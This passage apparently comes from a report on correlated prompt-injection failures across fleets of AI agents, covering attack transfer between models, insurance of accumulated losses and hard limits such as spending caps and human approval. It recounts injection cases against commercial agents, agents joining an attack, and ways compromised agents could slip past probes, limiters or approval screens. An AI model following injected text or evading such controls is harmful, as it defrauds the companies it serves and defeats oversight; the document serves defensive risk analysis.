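The conclusion is sound, but the asymmetry reflects how often each model failed. Every model faced the same 630 cases, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both failed on 71 of them. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's 80 failures and 26% of DeepSeek-R1's 273. Any two models with such different failure rates would show a similar imbalance, even if their failures were independent.

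The size of the overlap is better evidence of a shared weakness. If GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had failed independently, they would both have failed about 35 cases, half the actual number. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both failed 72 cases, where about 16 would be expected if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures is 0.66.

Much of this overlap may come from the design of the pages. Buttons caused 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures, although the researchers alternated between buttons and links. In a separate comparison on the copy of Gmail, three models failed 46% to 66% of the time with buttons and 6% to 9% with links. A website that lets strangers add something resembling a button can therefore be a common cause of failure for agents that run on different models.

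### Shared attacks on real products

One planted text can also mislead agents in commercial products. Korgul and colleagues cite security researchers who misled Perplexity's Comet browser with instructions hidden in Reddit posts, and Google's Gemini with invisible white text in Gmail. In another demonstration, text in a GitHub issue sent OpenAI's Operator agent to an attacker's website, which extracted private data. None of these demonstrations shows how many agents reading such a text would obey it.

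Large numbers of agents can also join an attack without an outsider planting any text. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one such attack.

### Splitting the fleet between two models

Suppose the example company moves 5,000 of its agents to a second model that is as robust as the first. As in the common-shock example, each model has a 0.5% chance each year of being hit by an attack that compromises every agent running on it. If all the agents run on one model, such an attack costs $100 million.

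If attacks never transfer, the most that one attack can take falls to $50 million, but the chance of a loss that large doubles to 1%, because either model may fail. The expected loss from these attacks stays at $500,000 a year. If an attack that works on one model also works on the other with probability *t*, then

chance of losing the whole fleet = 0.5% × *t*

chance of losing exactly half = 2 × 0.5% × (1 − *t*)

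The table ignores ordinary compromises and the small chance of two separate attacks in the same year.

| Transfer rate *t* | Yearly chance of losing $50 million | Yearly chance of losing $100 million | 99.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0% | $50 million |
| 44% | 0.56% | 0.22% | $72 million |
| 81% | 0.19% | 0.41% | $90.5 million |
| 100%, the same as one model | 0% | 0.50% | $100 million |

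At the measured transfer rates, the company keeps 19% to 56% of the reduction in expected shortfall that it would get without transfer. The 99% expected shortfall would show no benefit, because it is about $50 million in every row.

The results in the table depend on the assumption that a 44% transfer rate means 44% of attacks work on every agent running the second model and the rest work on none. But because the researchers ran each attack once, the rate could also mean that every attack works 44% of the times an agent reads it. An attack that compromised the first half of the fleet would then nearly always compromise about 2,200 agents in the second half as well, for a total loss of $72 million. Running each attack many times on both models would distinguish these cases.

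A determined thief can also prepare a separate attack for each model and send both. The split then makes more work for the thief but doesn't limit the loss. It protects better against a thief who has found one working text and sends it to everybody.

Adding a second model is much more worthwhile if it is about as robust as the first. If the second model's yearly chance of a full compromise were 2% instead of 0.5%, the expected yearly loss would rise from $500,000 to $1.25 million. If 60% of the attacks that compromise the stronger model also worked on the weaker one, the yearly chance of losing the whole fleet would fall from 0.5% to 0.3%. That reduction would add $750,000 a year to the company's expected losses.

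### Shared errors on ordinary questions

Researchers have more data on ordinary mistakes than on prompt injection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in all. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

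Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on one set and seven on the other after controlling for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Buying from two vendors therefore seems to provide less variety than one might expect, at least among the best models.

The 60% figure describes what two models do when both are wrong. It is not the correlation *r* between their failures, which depends on how often they are wrong together. Other studies measure joint failure more directly. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found that whether one model got a problem right correlated with whether another did, at 0.38 to 0.65 depending on the pair.

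Such correlations can arise even if the models have no flaw in common, because some questions are hard for everyone. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a model fails on input *x*, and suppose that two models have the same *q*(*x*) and fail independently on any given input. Then

P(both fail) = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*

For example, suppose that one attack email in 100 works 10% of the time on either model, and the rest never work. Each model then has a failure rate of 0.1%. If failures were independent across all emails, both models would fail together on one email in a million, but the actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 100 in a million. If the company assumed independence, it would underestimate joint failures a hundredfold, even if it had measured each model's failure rate perfectly.

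*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found this effect when language models had to work out what a teammate in a card game believed. Differences in difficulty alone predicted joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. Mixing models removed the additional errors that copies of one model share, but not those due to difficulty. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in different small models' estimates had a correlation of 0.591. By the formula for effective sample size, 30 such estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

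Shared errors weaken any safeguard that relies on a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors also weaken review by another model. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when they match its own.

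The errors that every model makes matter most for the worst case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A Gaussian copula fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%, missing more than half of these joint failures.

That estimate is based on 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 could have wrong answer keys, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* raises as a cause of shared error in its own data. Checking the 17 by hand would show how many are real failures. The estimate also comes from mathematics problems, so it doesn't account for a thief who actively looks for text on which all models fail.

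### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming combines the outputs of several versions of a program by vote, and it delivers its full benefit only if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that condition in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts their experiment, in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-launch decision program from the same specification without communicating. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures.

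The experiment's programmers were students with a similar education who worked from a single document, so their errors may have overlapped more than those of professional teams using different methods. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller argued that deliberately using different methods could make versions of a program more reliable together. Les Hatton argued that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated, since voting helps as long as some of the errors differ.

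Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found support for both sides. They combined 23 models with five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

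Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. In 68% of possible groups of three, the majority never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million, so correlation removed most of the theoretical benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites another study in which combining models brought less than half the reliability gain expected if they failed independently.

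The same paper points out that using different models does not correct an error in the specification. If the example company tells all its agents to accept new bank details from any known supplier's address, a thief who takes over that address can steal through agents on both models. Measuring transfer between the models would not reveal the problem, because every agent would be doing what the company asked.

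### Whether layered safeguards fail independently

Auto mode, the set of safeguards behind Claude Opus 5's clean browser result, consists of probes on incoming content and a classifier on outgoing actions. According to Anthropic, the two act on different data "so that the two layers fail independently". Statistical independence requires that an attack's chance of passing one layer be the same whether or not it passes the other, and acting on different data does not guarantee this.

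A believable email about a supplier's new bank account could pass the probe as ordinary business correspondence, and the resulting payment could pass the classifier as an ordinary payment to a supplier. The email's plausibility would then be a common cause of both failures. The clean browser result with both safeguards on doesn't settle whether the safeguards tend to fail together, because strong but correlated safeguards could equally have produced it.

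Anthropic's coding tests allow a partial check of a different pair of layers, the model's own resistance and the probes. The table shows results from 8,000 attempts on each model with extended reasoning on.

| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Reduction | Scenarios with a success, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% | 13 and 4 |
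| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% | 23 and 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 71% | 7 and 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% | 8 and 11 |

If the probes missed attacks independently of the model, they should remove about the same share of successful attacks whichever model they protect. They removed around 70% for three models but only 9% for Mythos 5. Most of the attacks that still worked on Mythos 5 may have been of a kind the probes also missed.

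Chance could explain part of the difference. The Mythos 5 rates correspond to about 36 successes without probes and 33 with them, concentrated in a few scenarios. The number of vulnerable scenarios rose from eight to 11 with the probes on. A filter is unlikely to cause that increase, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. But a company that measured a 68% reduction on Opus 5 would have no good reason to expect the same on Mythos 5. If the example fleet's 0.2% rate were for a model without probes, a 68% reduction would cut the fleet's expected yearly loss from $730,000 to about $235,000, while a 9% reduction would cut it only to about $665,000.

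The similar reductions for the other three models don't prove independence either. Suppose the probes catch 95% of all attacks but only 68% of those that work on Opus 5. If the probes and the model failed independently, the success rate with probes would be 0.028%, about a sixth of the actual 0.18%. Testing for independence requires knowing the share of all attacks that the probes catch, including those the model would have ignored anyway.

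When Opus 5 operated a computer with extended reasoning, the probes cut the rate of successful attempts from 0.54% to 0.25%, but one of the 14 scenarios remained vulnerable. In that scenario, an attacker would need about 20 attempts instead of nine for a 50% chance of success. Without extended reasoning, the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with the probes, a difference of one successful attempt. At best, the probes made a persistent attacker take longer to succeed.

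The example company can check whether its own layers fail together by running the same attacks against each one separately and comparing the results. Suppose that of 10,000 attacks, 200 fool the model and 500 pass the filter. If the layers failed independently, about ten attacks would do both. If 60 do, the filter stops only 70% of the attacks that fool the model, although it stops 95% overall. The company should use the 70% in its risk chain, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises measuring this dependence again whenever a model is updated. An attacker who can practise against both layers will look for more texts like those 60, so the share the filter stops may fall below 70%.

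## How insurers treat losses that arrive together

The example company could pay an insurer to take on its worst losses. An insurer pools premiums from many customers and uses them to compensate the few who have a loss that year. It doesn't need to know which customers will have a loss, as long as it can predict roughly how many will. A cause shared by all customers makes this number unpredictable, because it can produce no claims for decades and then a claim from every customer at once.

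### Why pooling stops working

Suppose an insurer sells the same policy to many companies like the example company. Each has a 0.5% chance per year of a fleet-wide attack that costs $100 million, and the policy then pays its limit of $50 million. Claims average $250,000 per policy per year, but an insurer that held only this much would run out of money in a bad year. The table shows how much the insurer needs per policy to pay every claim in 999 years out of 1,000.

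| Policies sold | Attacks strike customers independently | One attack strikes every customer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 million | $50 million |
| 1,000 | $650,000 | $50 million |
| 10,000 | $365,000 | $50 million |

With 1,000 policies and independent attacks, the insurer expects five claims a year and gets more than 13 in less than one year in 1,000. At $50 million each, 13 claims cost $650 million, or $650,000 per policy. As the insurer adds policies, the amount per policy falls towards the average yearly loss per policy. If one attack strikes every customer, each new policy adds another $50 million to the same year's losses, so the amount per policy stays at $50 million. This is true even if the shared attack accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of each policy's 0.5% yearly chance of a claim, since 0.2% is still more than one year in 1,000.

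This difference determines whether companies would buy the policy. If investors want an 8% annual return on the money the insurer holds beyond the average claim, the premium for 10,000 independent policies is about $259,000 before the insurer's other costs. With the shared attack, it is about $4.2 million. Under the earlier model of caution, in which each doubling of wealth is worth the same, a company worth $1 billion would pay at most about $270,000, and one worth $150 million about $520,000. Both would buy at the lower premium but not at the higher one.

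Insurers call the build-up of exposure to a single event across many policies "accumulation". A property insurer can limit it by not covering too many houses on one stretch of coast. With AI agents, exposure builds up when customers share a model, cloud service or payment platform, which their addresses do not reveal. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the enterprise market for the underlying models. The report has more than thirty authors from insurers, AI developers and research groups, including the governance institute GovAI. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents.

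Trout and colleagues point out that most application developers keep a backup with a second provider. The backup helps in an outage, but it would not protect the example fleet from theft, because a compromised agent keeps working, so nothing prompts the company to switch.

### How a catastrophe model works

Insurers estimate accumulated losses with catastrophe models, which they have long used for hurricanes and earthquakes. A model for cyber losses takes six steps:

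1. Record which providers, models and services each customer depends on.
2. List the events that could hit many customers, and give each event a yearly frequency.
3. Estimate each event's footprint, meaning the customers it would reach.
4. Estimate each customer's loss from the outage or theft, and apply the policy's terms to get the claim.
5. Simulate many thousands of years, drawing events at random and adding up the claims in each year.
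6. Rank the years by total claims and read off the exceedance curve.

Suppose the insurer has sold 1,000 policies to companies like the example company, and half of these customers use the same provider. The policies also cover outages after an eight-hour waiting period. A customer that loses $12,500 for each hour without its agents would claim $200,000 for a 24-hour outage. The table lists three invented events, each of which can happen at most once a year.

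| Event | Yearly chance | Customers hit | Claim per customer | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour outage at the largest provider | 1 in 10 | 500 | $200,000 | $100 million |
| Attack on one model, stopped after 1,000 agents per customer | 1 in 50 | 100 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Attack that works on all the main models | 1 in 500 | 600 | $50 million | $30 billion |

The insurer has a 12% chance of paying at least $100 million in a year, a 2.2% chance of paying at least $1 billion, and a 0.2% chance of paying $30 billion or more. Its claims average $90 million a year, and two-thirds of that average comes from the 0.2% chance of paying $30 billion or more.

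A simulation of 100,000 years would include this event about 200 times and produce a smooth curve. But the simulation adds no evidence about the frequency, which the modeller chose in step 2. If the true frequency is 1 in 100, average claims are $330 million a year, and if it is 1 in 2,500, they are $42 million. No insurer has seen such an attack, so insurers can't tell from their records which frequency is right. The footprint is easier to study, for instance by testing whether attacks on one model transfer to others.

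The map of dependencies also has gaps. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, explains that an external scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. A company that uses it to summarise documents could produce the same scan result as one with 10,000 agents that make payments. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date.

Laux and colleagues work for CyberCube, which sells catastrophe models to insurers and so gains if insurers decide they need one for AI. They sort AI losses into six families of events. The family most likely to hit many customers at once is failure in the AI supply chain, such as a poisoned model, a flaw in a widely used connector, an outage or the withdrawal of a model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for three days before a shutdown that Laux and colleagues attribute to the US government,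 and it returned on July 1. They also expect self-spreading AI worms to hit many organisations, while a deepfake fraud usually targets one. Their report can help an insurer list events, but it doesn't give the frequencies or losses needed to price them.

### The CrowdStrike outage as a check

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage is a useful check on catastrophe models because it was a real event in which one known cause led to many losses at once.

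A list of a supplier's customers is a poor guide to how far a failure will spread. For example, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, so it mostly hit Windows machines that were online during that time. A model that assumed every CrowdStrike customer would lose all its computers would have greatly overstated the damage.

Estimates of the loss vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars for the whole US economy. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud outages, put the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion. CyberCube made its estimate after the outage, and the top of its range is still nearly four times the bottom, so a forecast for an event that hasn't happened should have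 a wider range.

The outage is weak evidence of how often such events happen. If it was the only event of its kind in thirty years of cyber insurance, the true rate could be anywhere from about one every five years to one every 1,200 years, with 95% confidence. The outage is a better check on the outage row of the table than on the theft rows, because CrowdStrike wasn't trying to cause damage and the computers worked again once repaired.

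### What policies cover in late 2026

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in May 2026. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, insurers claimed to cover the threat in 52.7%, excluded it in 19.7%, and neither clearly covered nor excluded it in 27.5%. The claims of cover come largely from marketing material, so Leung and colleagues treat the 52.7% as an upper bound.

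Several insurers offer cover for invented answers, copyright claims and data leaks, but the cover available doesn't closely match the incidents that have occurred. A companion study that Leung and colleagues cite examined 3,054 public incidents. Insurers claimed that seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

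Prompt injection often falls in the silent category. A standard cyber policy covers unauthorised access to a computer system, but Leung and colleagues note that insurers may dispute whether an injection counts as such access. In the example fleet, the thief never logs in, and the agent pays with the company's valid credentials.

Even when a policy clearly covers the theft, it may be unclear whether the theft counts as one event or many. Suppose one email is used to steal $10,000 from each of the 10,000 agents, and the policy has a deductible of $25,000 per event. If each theft is a separate event, every loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If all the thefts are one event, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, and suggest that AI policies define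 what links losses into a single event.

Insurers are removing some of the ambiguity by excluding AI. Since January 2026, standard forms have let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional errors policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are adding exclusions faster than they are adding new cover, though her company aims to sell underwriters the evidence they would need to price AI.

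Cyber policies have changed less. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a December analysis by the UK law firm Stewarts, reports that these policies do not yet commonly contain AI exclusions that would affect the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The victim's policy may therefore pay even though agents carried out the attack. The company that runs the agents is less certain to be covered, because its own cyber policy may require a "system failure", and a policy for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act.

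Dedicated AI policies have low limits. AIUC offers up to $50 million, and Armilla, another specialist, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re's policy for model errors also covers up to $50 million, half of what the example fleet can lose. In the same article, the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the largest AI companies want billions in cover that does not exist. Insurers publish less about prices than about limits. Trout and colleagues call the products expensive and cite a survey in which more than two-thirds of business leaders were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated cover.

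### Uninsurable or unpriced

Leung and colleagues argue that reliance on a few model providers is the only new insurance problem in their study. They say it breaks three conditions for private insurance because losses are not independent, losses have no upper limit, and customers wouldn't pay a premium that covered them. None of the products they examined covers the accumulated losses of many insured companies.

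Trout and colleagues agree that the losses are correlated but think that much of the risk is merely unpriced. They estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention them. They argue that insurers could offer companies cover in the billions by 2030 by sharing incident data, mapping dependencies and building catastrophe models. For catastrophes below $50 billion, they expect private insurers to give limited cover, and above that virtually none. One thousand policies with the $50 million limit would reach this threshold if every customer claimed the full amount at once.

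An insurer can cap its maximum loss by choosing its limits and how many policies it sells, so the claim that the loss has no bound is too strong. The harder problem is whether customers can afford the premium. The $4.2 million figure is based on the insurer holding $50 million for each policy and using it for nothing else. But a large insurer can use the same money to back policies against hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks that are unlikely to strike in the same year. If the money backed about 15 unrelated risks of similar size, the premium would fall to roughly $515,000, and the company worth $150 million might buy the policy. Sharing money this way is plausible for an event that costs insurers $1 billion, but much less plausible at $50 billion, because few other risks are that large and a single such event could use up the money that backs them all.

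The insurer would still need to estimate how often such losses occur. Trout and colleagues offer nuclear power as an encouraging precedent. Early insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and later experience showed that this was roughly right. A government report estimated one per 20,000. But reactors change slowly and their insurers could inspect them for years, whereas agents change within months and attackers look for flaws that inspectors missed.

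To make up for the lack of loss records, Trout and colleagues would base prices on tests. In simplified form, their formula is

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments × accumulation loading / (1 − profit margin)

where the adjustments reflect the system and the sector. The accumulation loading is the extra charge for losses that arrive together. In the pooling example it would be about 1.04 for 10,000 independent policies and 17 for the shared attack. The loading depends on what else the insurer has sold, so two insurers with the same test results could reasonably quote the example company very different prices.

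They also propose using red-teaming to bound severity. For the example fleet, an enforced ceiling of $10,000 per agent is a safer bound than red-teaming that finds no attacks.

Cyber insurance suggests that a market can survive for decades without solving the problem of losses that arrive together. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers still pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, and that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. AI insurance could develop the same way, with many small policies and little cover for a disaster.

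### What each remedy removes

Insurers and governments have several ways to deal with accumulation, and each removes a different obstacle.

| Remedy | Obstacle it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The insurer's need to hold money for the event | The customer bears the whole loss |
| Sublimit (a lower limit for one kind of loss) | The lack of a bound on the insurer's total loss | The customer bears most of the loss |
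| Reinsurance | The concentration of the loss in one insurer | Reinsurers may back many insurers hit by the same event |
| Catastrophe bond | The shortage of money within the insurance industry | The trigger may not match the loss |
| Public backstop | Losses too large for private money | Taxpayers bear the risk, and companies may take less care |

In the $30 billion event, a sublimit of $1 million would reduce the insurer's claims to $600 million, but each of the 600 customers could still lose $99 million. Insurers also need evidence to enforce exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, but concede that without good logs, adjusters often can't tell such losses from those caused by mistakes in the customer's setup. A prompt injection against the example fleet involves both causes, since the model followed the injected instruction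 and the company gave the agent the power to make payments.

Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, spreads the loss among firms that also cover unrelated disasters. A mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, can help similarly by covering small losses itself and buying protection against large ones. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for AI developers, and Afroze, in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes AI agent insurance inspired by shipowners' mutual clubs. But if all the members use the same model, a mutual is exposed to the same accumulation of losses as any other insurer.

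With a catastrophe bond, investors put up money in advance and lose it if a stated event occurs. Leung and colleagues think these bonds have not developed for AI because nobody has agreed on what should trigger a payout. A bond that pays when a provider is offline for 12 hours would pay nothing after a theft from the example fleet, because the provider would have stayed online. A bond that pays according to insurers' actual claims would avoid this mismatch, but investors would have to trust the insurers' choice of customers.

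For the largest losses, both groups of researchers consider a government backstop like the one the United States created for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted large construction projects until the government intervened. Leung and colleagues rank a backstop as the last remedy likely to appear, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. They also think it would weaken companies' incentive to prevent losses more than any other remedy would, so insurers and customers would have to bear part of each loss.

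## Limits on harm that hold when the agent is compromised

The example company may be unable to insure its largest losses at a price it would accept, but it can use hard limits to make some losses impossible. A hard limit is a restriction enforced outside the model that holds even when the model is compromised. For example, a payment service can refuse any order above a set amount.

Filters, training and detection probes make a compromise less likely, while hard limits cap the loss if one occurs. A filter that halved the fleet's chance of compromise would cut the expected yearly loss from $730,000 to $365,000, and so would halving each agent's $10,000 ceiling. But one email that compromises every agent could still cost $100 million with the better filter, compared with at most $50 million with the lower ceiling. The company can calculate this $50 million maximum without knowing how often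 attacks occur, how well they transfer or how strongly its agents' failures are correlated.

### The bounding argument

The argument for such a bound has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker may control every word the model produces.
2. The agent can affect the world only through an enforcer, which is ordinary software that allows or refuses each request.
3. The enforcer follows fixed rules, and the attacker can change neither the rules nor the records they rely on.
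4. The company knows every sequence of actions that the rules allow and the loss each could cause.
5. The loss therefore cannot exceed the largest of those losses.

If Π is the set of allowed sequences and *L*(π) is the loss from sequence π, then

loss ≤ the maximum of *L*(π) over all π in Π

The first premise is deliberately pessimistic. Real attackers have less control than it assumes, so the bound may be far above any actual loss, but it remains valid. The other three premises can be false.

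The second premise fails if the agent can act in a way the company forgot to list. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) lists seven assumptions that a deployment must satisfy before proofs about an agent's security apply to it. One is that the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the enforcer, which is false for an agent with an unsupervised web browser. Another is that attackers cannot write to the sources the enforcer trusts. A shared calendar breaks this assumption if outsiders can send invitations to it.

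Bugs in the enforcer can also break the bound. Suppose two $6,000 orders from one agent arrive at the same time, and the enforcer checks each against the $10,000 ceiling before it records either. Both pass, and $12,000 leaves the account. Dongol's proofs exclude this case by assuming that the enforcer decides one request at a time.

Actions that are harmless on their own can combine to make the fourth premise false. An agent that is allowed to update suppliers' bank details and to pay known suppliers can pay anyone, although neither permission seems to allow this. With 20 possible actions there are 3.2 million sequences of five, too many to inspect by hand. The practical solution is to choose rules whose effect doesn't depend on the order of actions, such as a limit on the running total of all money paid out.

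Even a correct list goes out of date as permissions grow. If employees raise the ceiling to $50,000 for one agent in ten to handle urgent invoices and forget to lower it afterwards, the most the fleet can lose rises from $100 million to $140 million. The company should therefore recalculate the bound from the permissions currently in force.

### Least privilege and spending caps

Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is allowed to take. The example fleet's payment service has this weakness. The company could replace the general credential with one that allows only payments from one account, up to a set limit.

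The Frontier Model Forum discusses a stricter version, in which an agent receives a permission for one task and loses it immediately afterwards. This limits how long a compromise can do damage. It suits occasional tasks better than recurring ones, since an agent that pays invoices every morning needs the same permission every morning.

A spending cap has to specify a period as well as an amount. A cap of $10,000 per payment lets a thief take up to $200,000 in 20 orders, and a cap of $10,000 per day allows a loss of $70,000 if nobody notices for a week. The fleet's ceiling of $10,000 per compromised agent therefore holds only if the cap applies to the agent's total spending and resets only after someone has checked the account.

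Caps also work better when they match each agent's needs. If nine in ten agents never need to pay out more than $1,000, lowering their caps to that amount reduces the most the fleet can lose from $100 million to $19 million, whichever agents attackers target. The expected loss falls to about $139,000 if attackers choose agents at random, but stays at $730,000 if they find and target the agents with the higher cap.

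A cap holds against any attacker who has to go through the enforcer, even one who completely controls the model. It can also block legitimate payments. The company can estimate how many before it introduces the cap by replaying last year's payments and counting those the cap would have blocked.

### A limit for the whole fleet

A company that caps each agent's losses also needs a cap on the total, because 10,000 agents that can each lose $10,000 can together lose $100 million. If the company allows at most $1 million an hour in payments across all agents and stops every payment after three hours, it can lose at most $3 million before the stop.

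Whether this figure is correct depends on how the stop works. If payments stop only after three hours at the full limit, a thief who takes $990,000 an hour never triggers the stop and collects $23.8 million in a day. The company could instead require a person to check the accounts and renew the fleet's permission to pay every three hours. Then at most $3 million can leave between checks, but the total can grow if a check misses the theft. The loss can also exceed $3 million if the limiter's count resets at the start of each clock hour. The period from 9:30 to 12:30 touches four clock hours, so $4 million can leave. Counting payments over the previous 60 minutes prevents this.

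The limiter also must not read untrusted content. It can safely add up the amounts in the payment orders because those are the amounts that will leave the account, whoever chose them. But if it exempts refunds, a compromised agent can label every theft a refund. If a language model decides which payments look unusual, the text that fooled the agents may fool the limiter too.

A limit of $1 million an hour on all payments may be too low for the company's ordinary business. Suppose the fleet makes 100,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 go to accounts that the company has never paid before. If those 1,000 payments average $2,000 and are spread over eight working hours, they come to $250,000 an hour. A limit of $1 million an hour on payments to new accounts would then rarely block legitimate ones. But the $3 million bound would cover only theft through new accounts. To limit theft by someone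 who has taken over a real supplier's bank account, the company could refuse to pay any supplier more than the total of its open purchase orders.

In the common-shock example, where one attack has a 0.5% chance each year of compromising every agent, the limit would reduce the 99% expected shortfall from about $50 million to less than $2 million. If the software that enforces the limit failed in one out of 100 such attacks, the expected shortfall would still be below $2.5 million, but the largest possible loss would again be $100 million. The limit's dependence on this software is a reason to keep the software short.

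A shared limit also gives attackers a way to disrupt the company. One hundred compromised agents, each paying out $10,000, would use up the hourly limit and block everyone else's payments. Dongol proves a similar result for an agent that may send only one message. An injected message can use up the allowance before the agent sends the reply its user wanted. Reserving part of the hourly limit for each department would prevent a few compromised agents from blocking payments across the whole company.

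### Delay and reversal

Delaying payments gives the company time to notice a theft before the money leaves. In the earlier calculation, the company noticed 60% of thefts in time and bank recalls recovered half of those, which left an expected yearly loss of $511,000. If the company instead held every payment for a day and noticed the same 60% of thefts during that day, it could cancel all of those payments, and the expected loss would fall to $292,000.

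A hold guarantees only that no money leaves for a day, whatever the attacker does. It prevents a loss only if someone or something detects the theft in that time, so the worst case remains $100 million. Legitimate payments also arrive a day late, which matters little for an invoice due in 30 days but a great deal for an urgent one. If the agent can skip the hold by marking a payment as urgent, an attacker who controls the agent can do the same.

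Making deletions reversible gives a firmer guarantee for files, though undoing an action doesn't help once a stranger has read a confidential email. The company can make the agent's delete command move files to a store that the agent's credentials can't reach, and erase them only after 30 days. A compromised agent could disrupt work but not permanently destroy files, provided someone notices within 30 days and the agent has no other way to overwrite them. Princeton University considers undo and rollback especially important for agents that work without human review, because nobody is there to catch an error before it takes effect.

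### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each payment prevents theft only if that person recognizes and rejects fraudulent requests. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that frequent requests for confirmation lead to fatigue and expose users to deception. The Frontier Model Forum calls it an open question whether approvals that users click through provide only the illusion of oversight. Neither source gives a measured rate at which tired reviewers approve bad requests, so a company would have to measure its own, for instance by inserting fake thefts among the real requests.

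Reviewer fatigue is likely because thefts are rare. The fleet makes 36.5 million payments a year, of which 73, or one in 500,000, are thefts. At 30 seconds per payment, reviewing them all would take about 180 full-time employees, most of whom would see no thefts in a given year. If people review only the 365,000 payments to new accounts, two reviewers are enough, but only about one request in 5,000 is a theft, so they still get little practice at refusing.

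Review also slows down a large attack. If all 10,000 agents request a fraudulent payment on the same afternoon, two reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each request can release at most 240 payments an hour. Even if they approve everything, the loss is at most $2.4 million an hour. Ten times the usual number of requests would probably also make them suspicious.

What the user approves matters as much as how carefully they check it. If the approval screen shows the agent's own summary, a compromised agent can describe a theft as a routine invoice, so the screen should take the account number and amount directly from the payment order. Dongol distinguishes approving a tool from approving an exact call. If the user approves the next email whatever it contains, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data under that approval. Approving the exact text and recipient prevents this because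 the agent can send nothing else. Dongol proves that exact approval protects the content of the user's data from an attacker who sees the agent's emails. An attacker who can also measure the timing of those emails may still learn whether a secret is identical to the approved text, which is a minor leak in most settings.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a test for which agents need human approval. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. The rule extends the lethal trifecta, which covers data theft, to include harmful actions such as payments.

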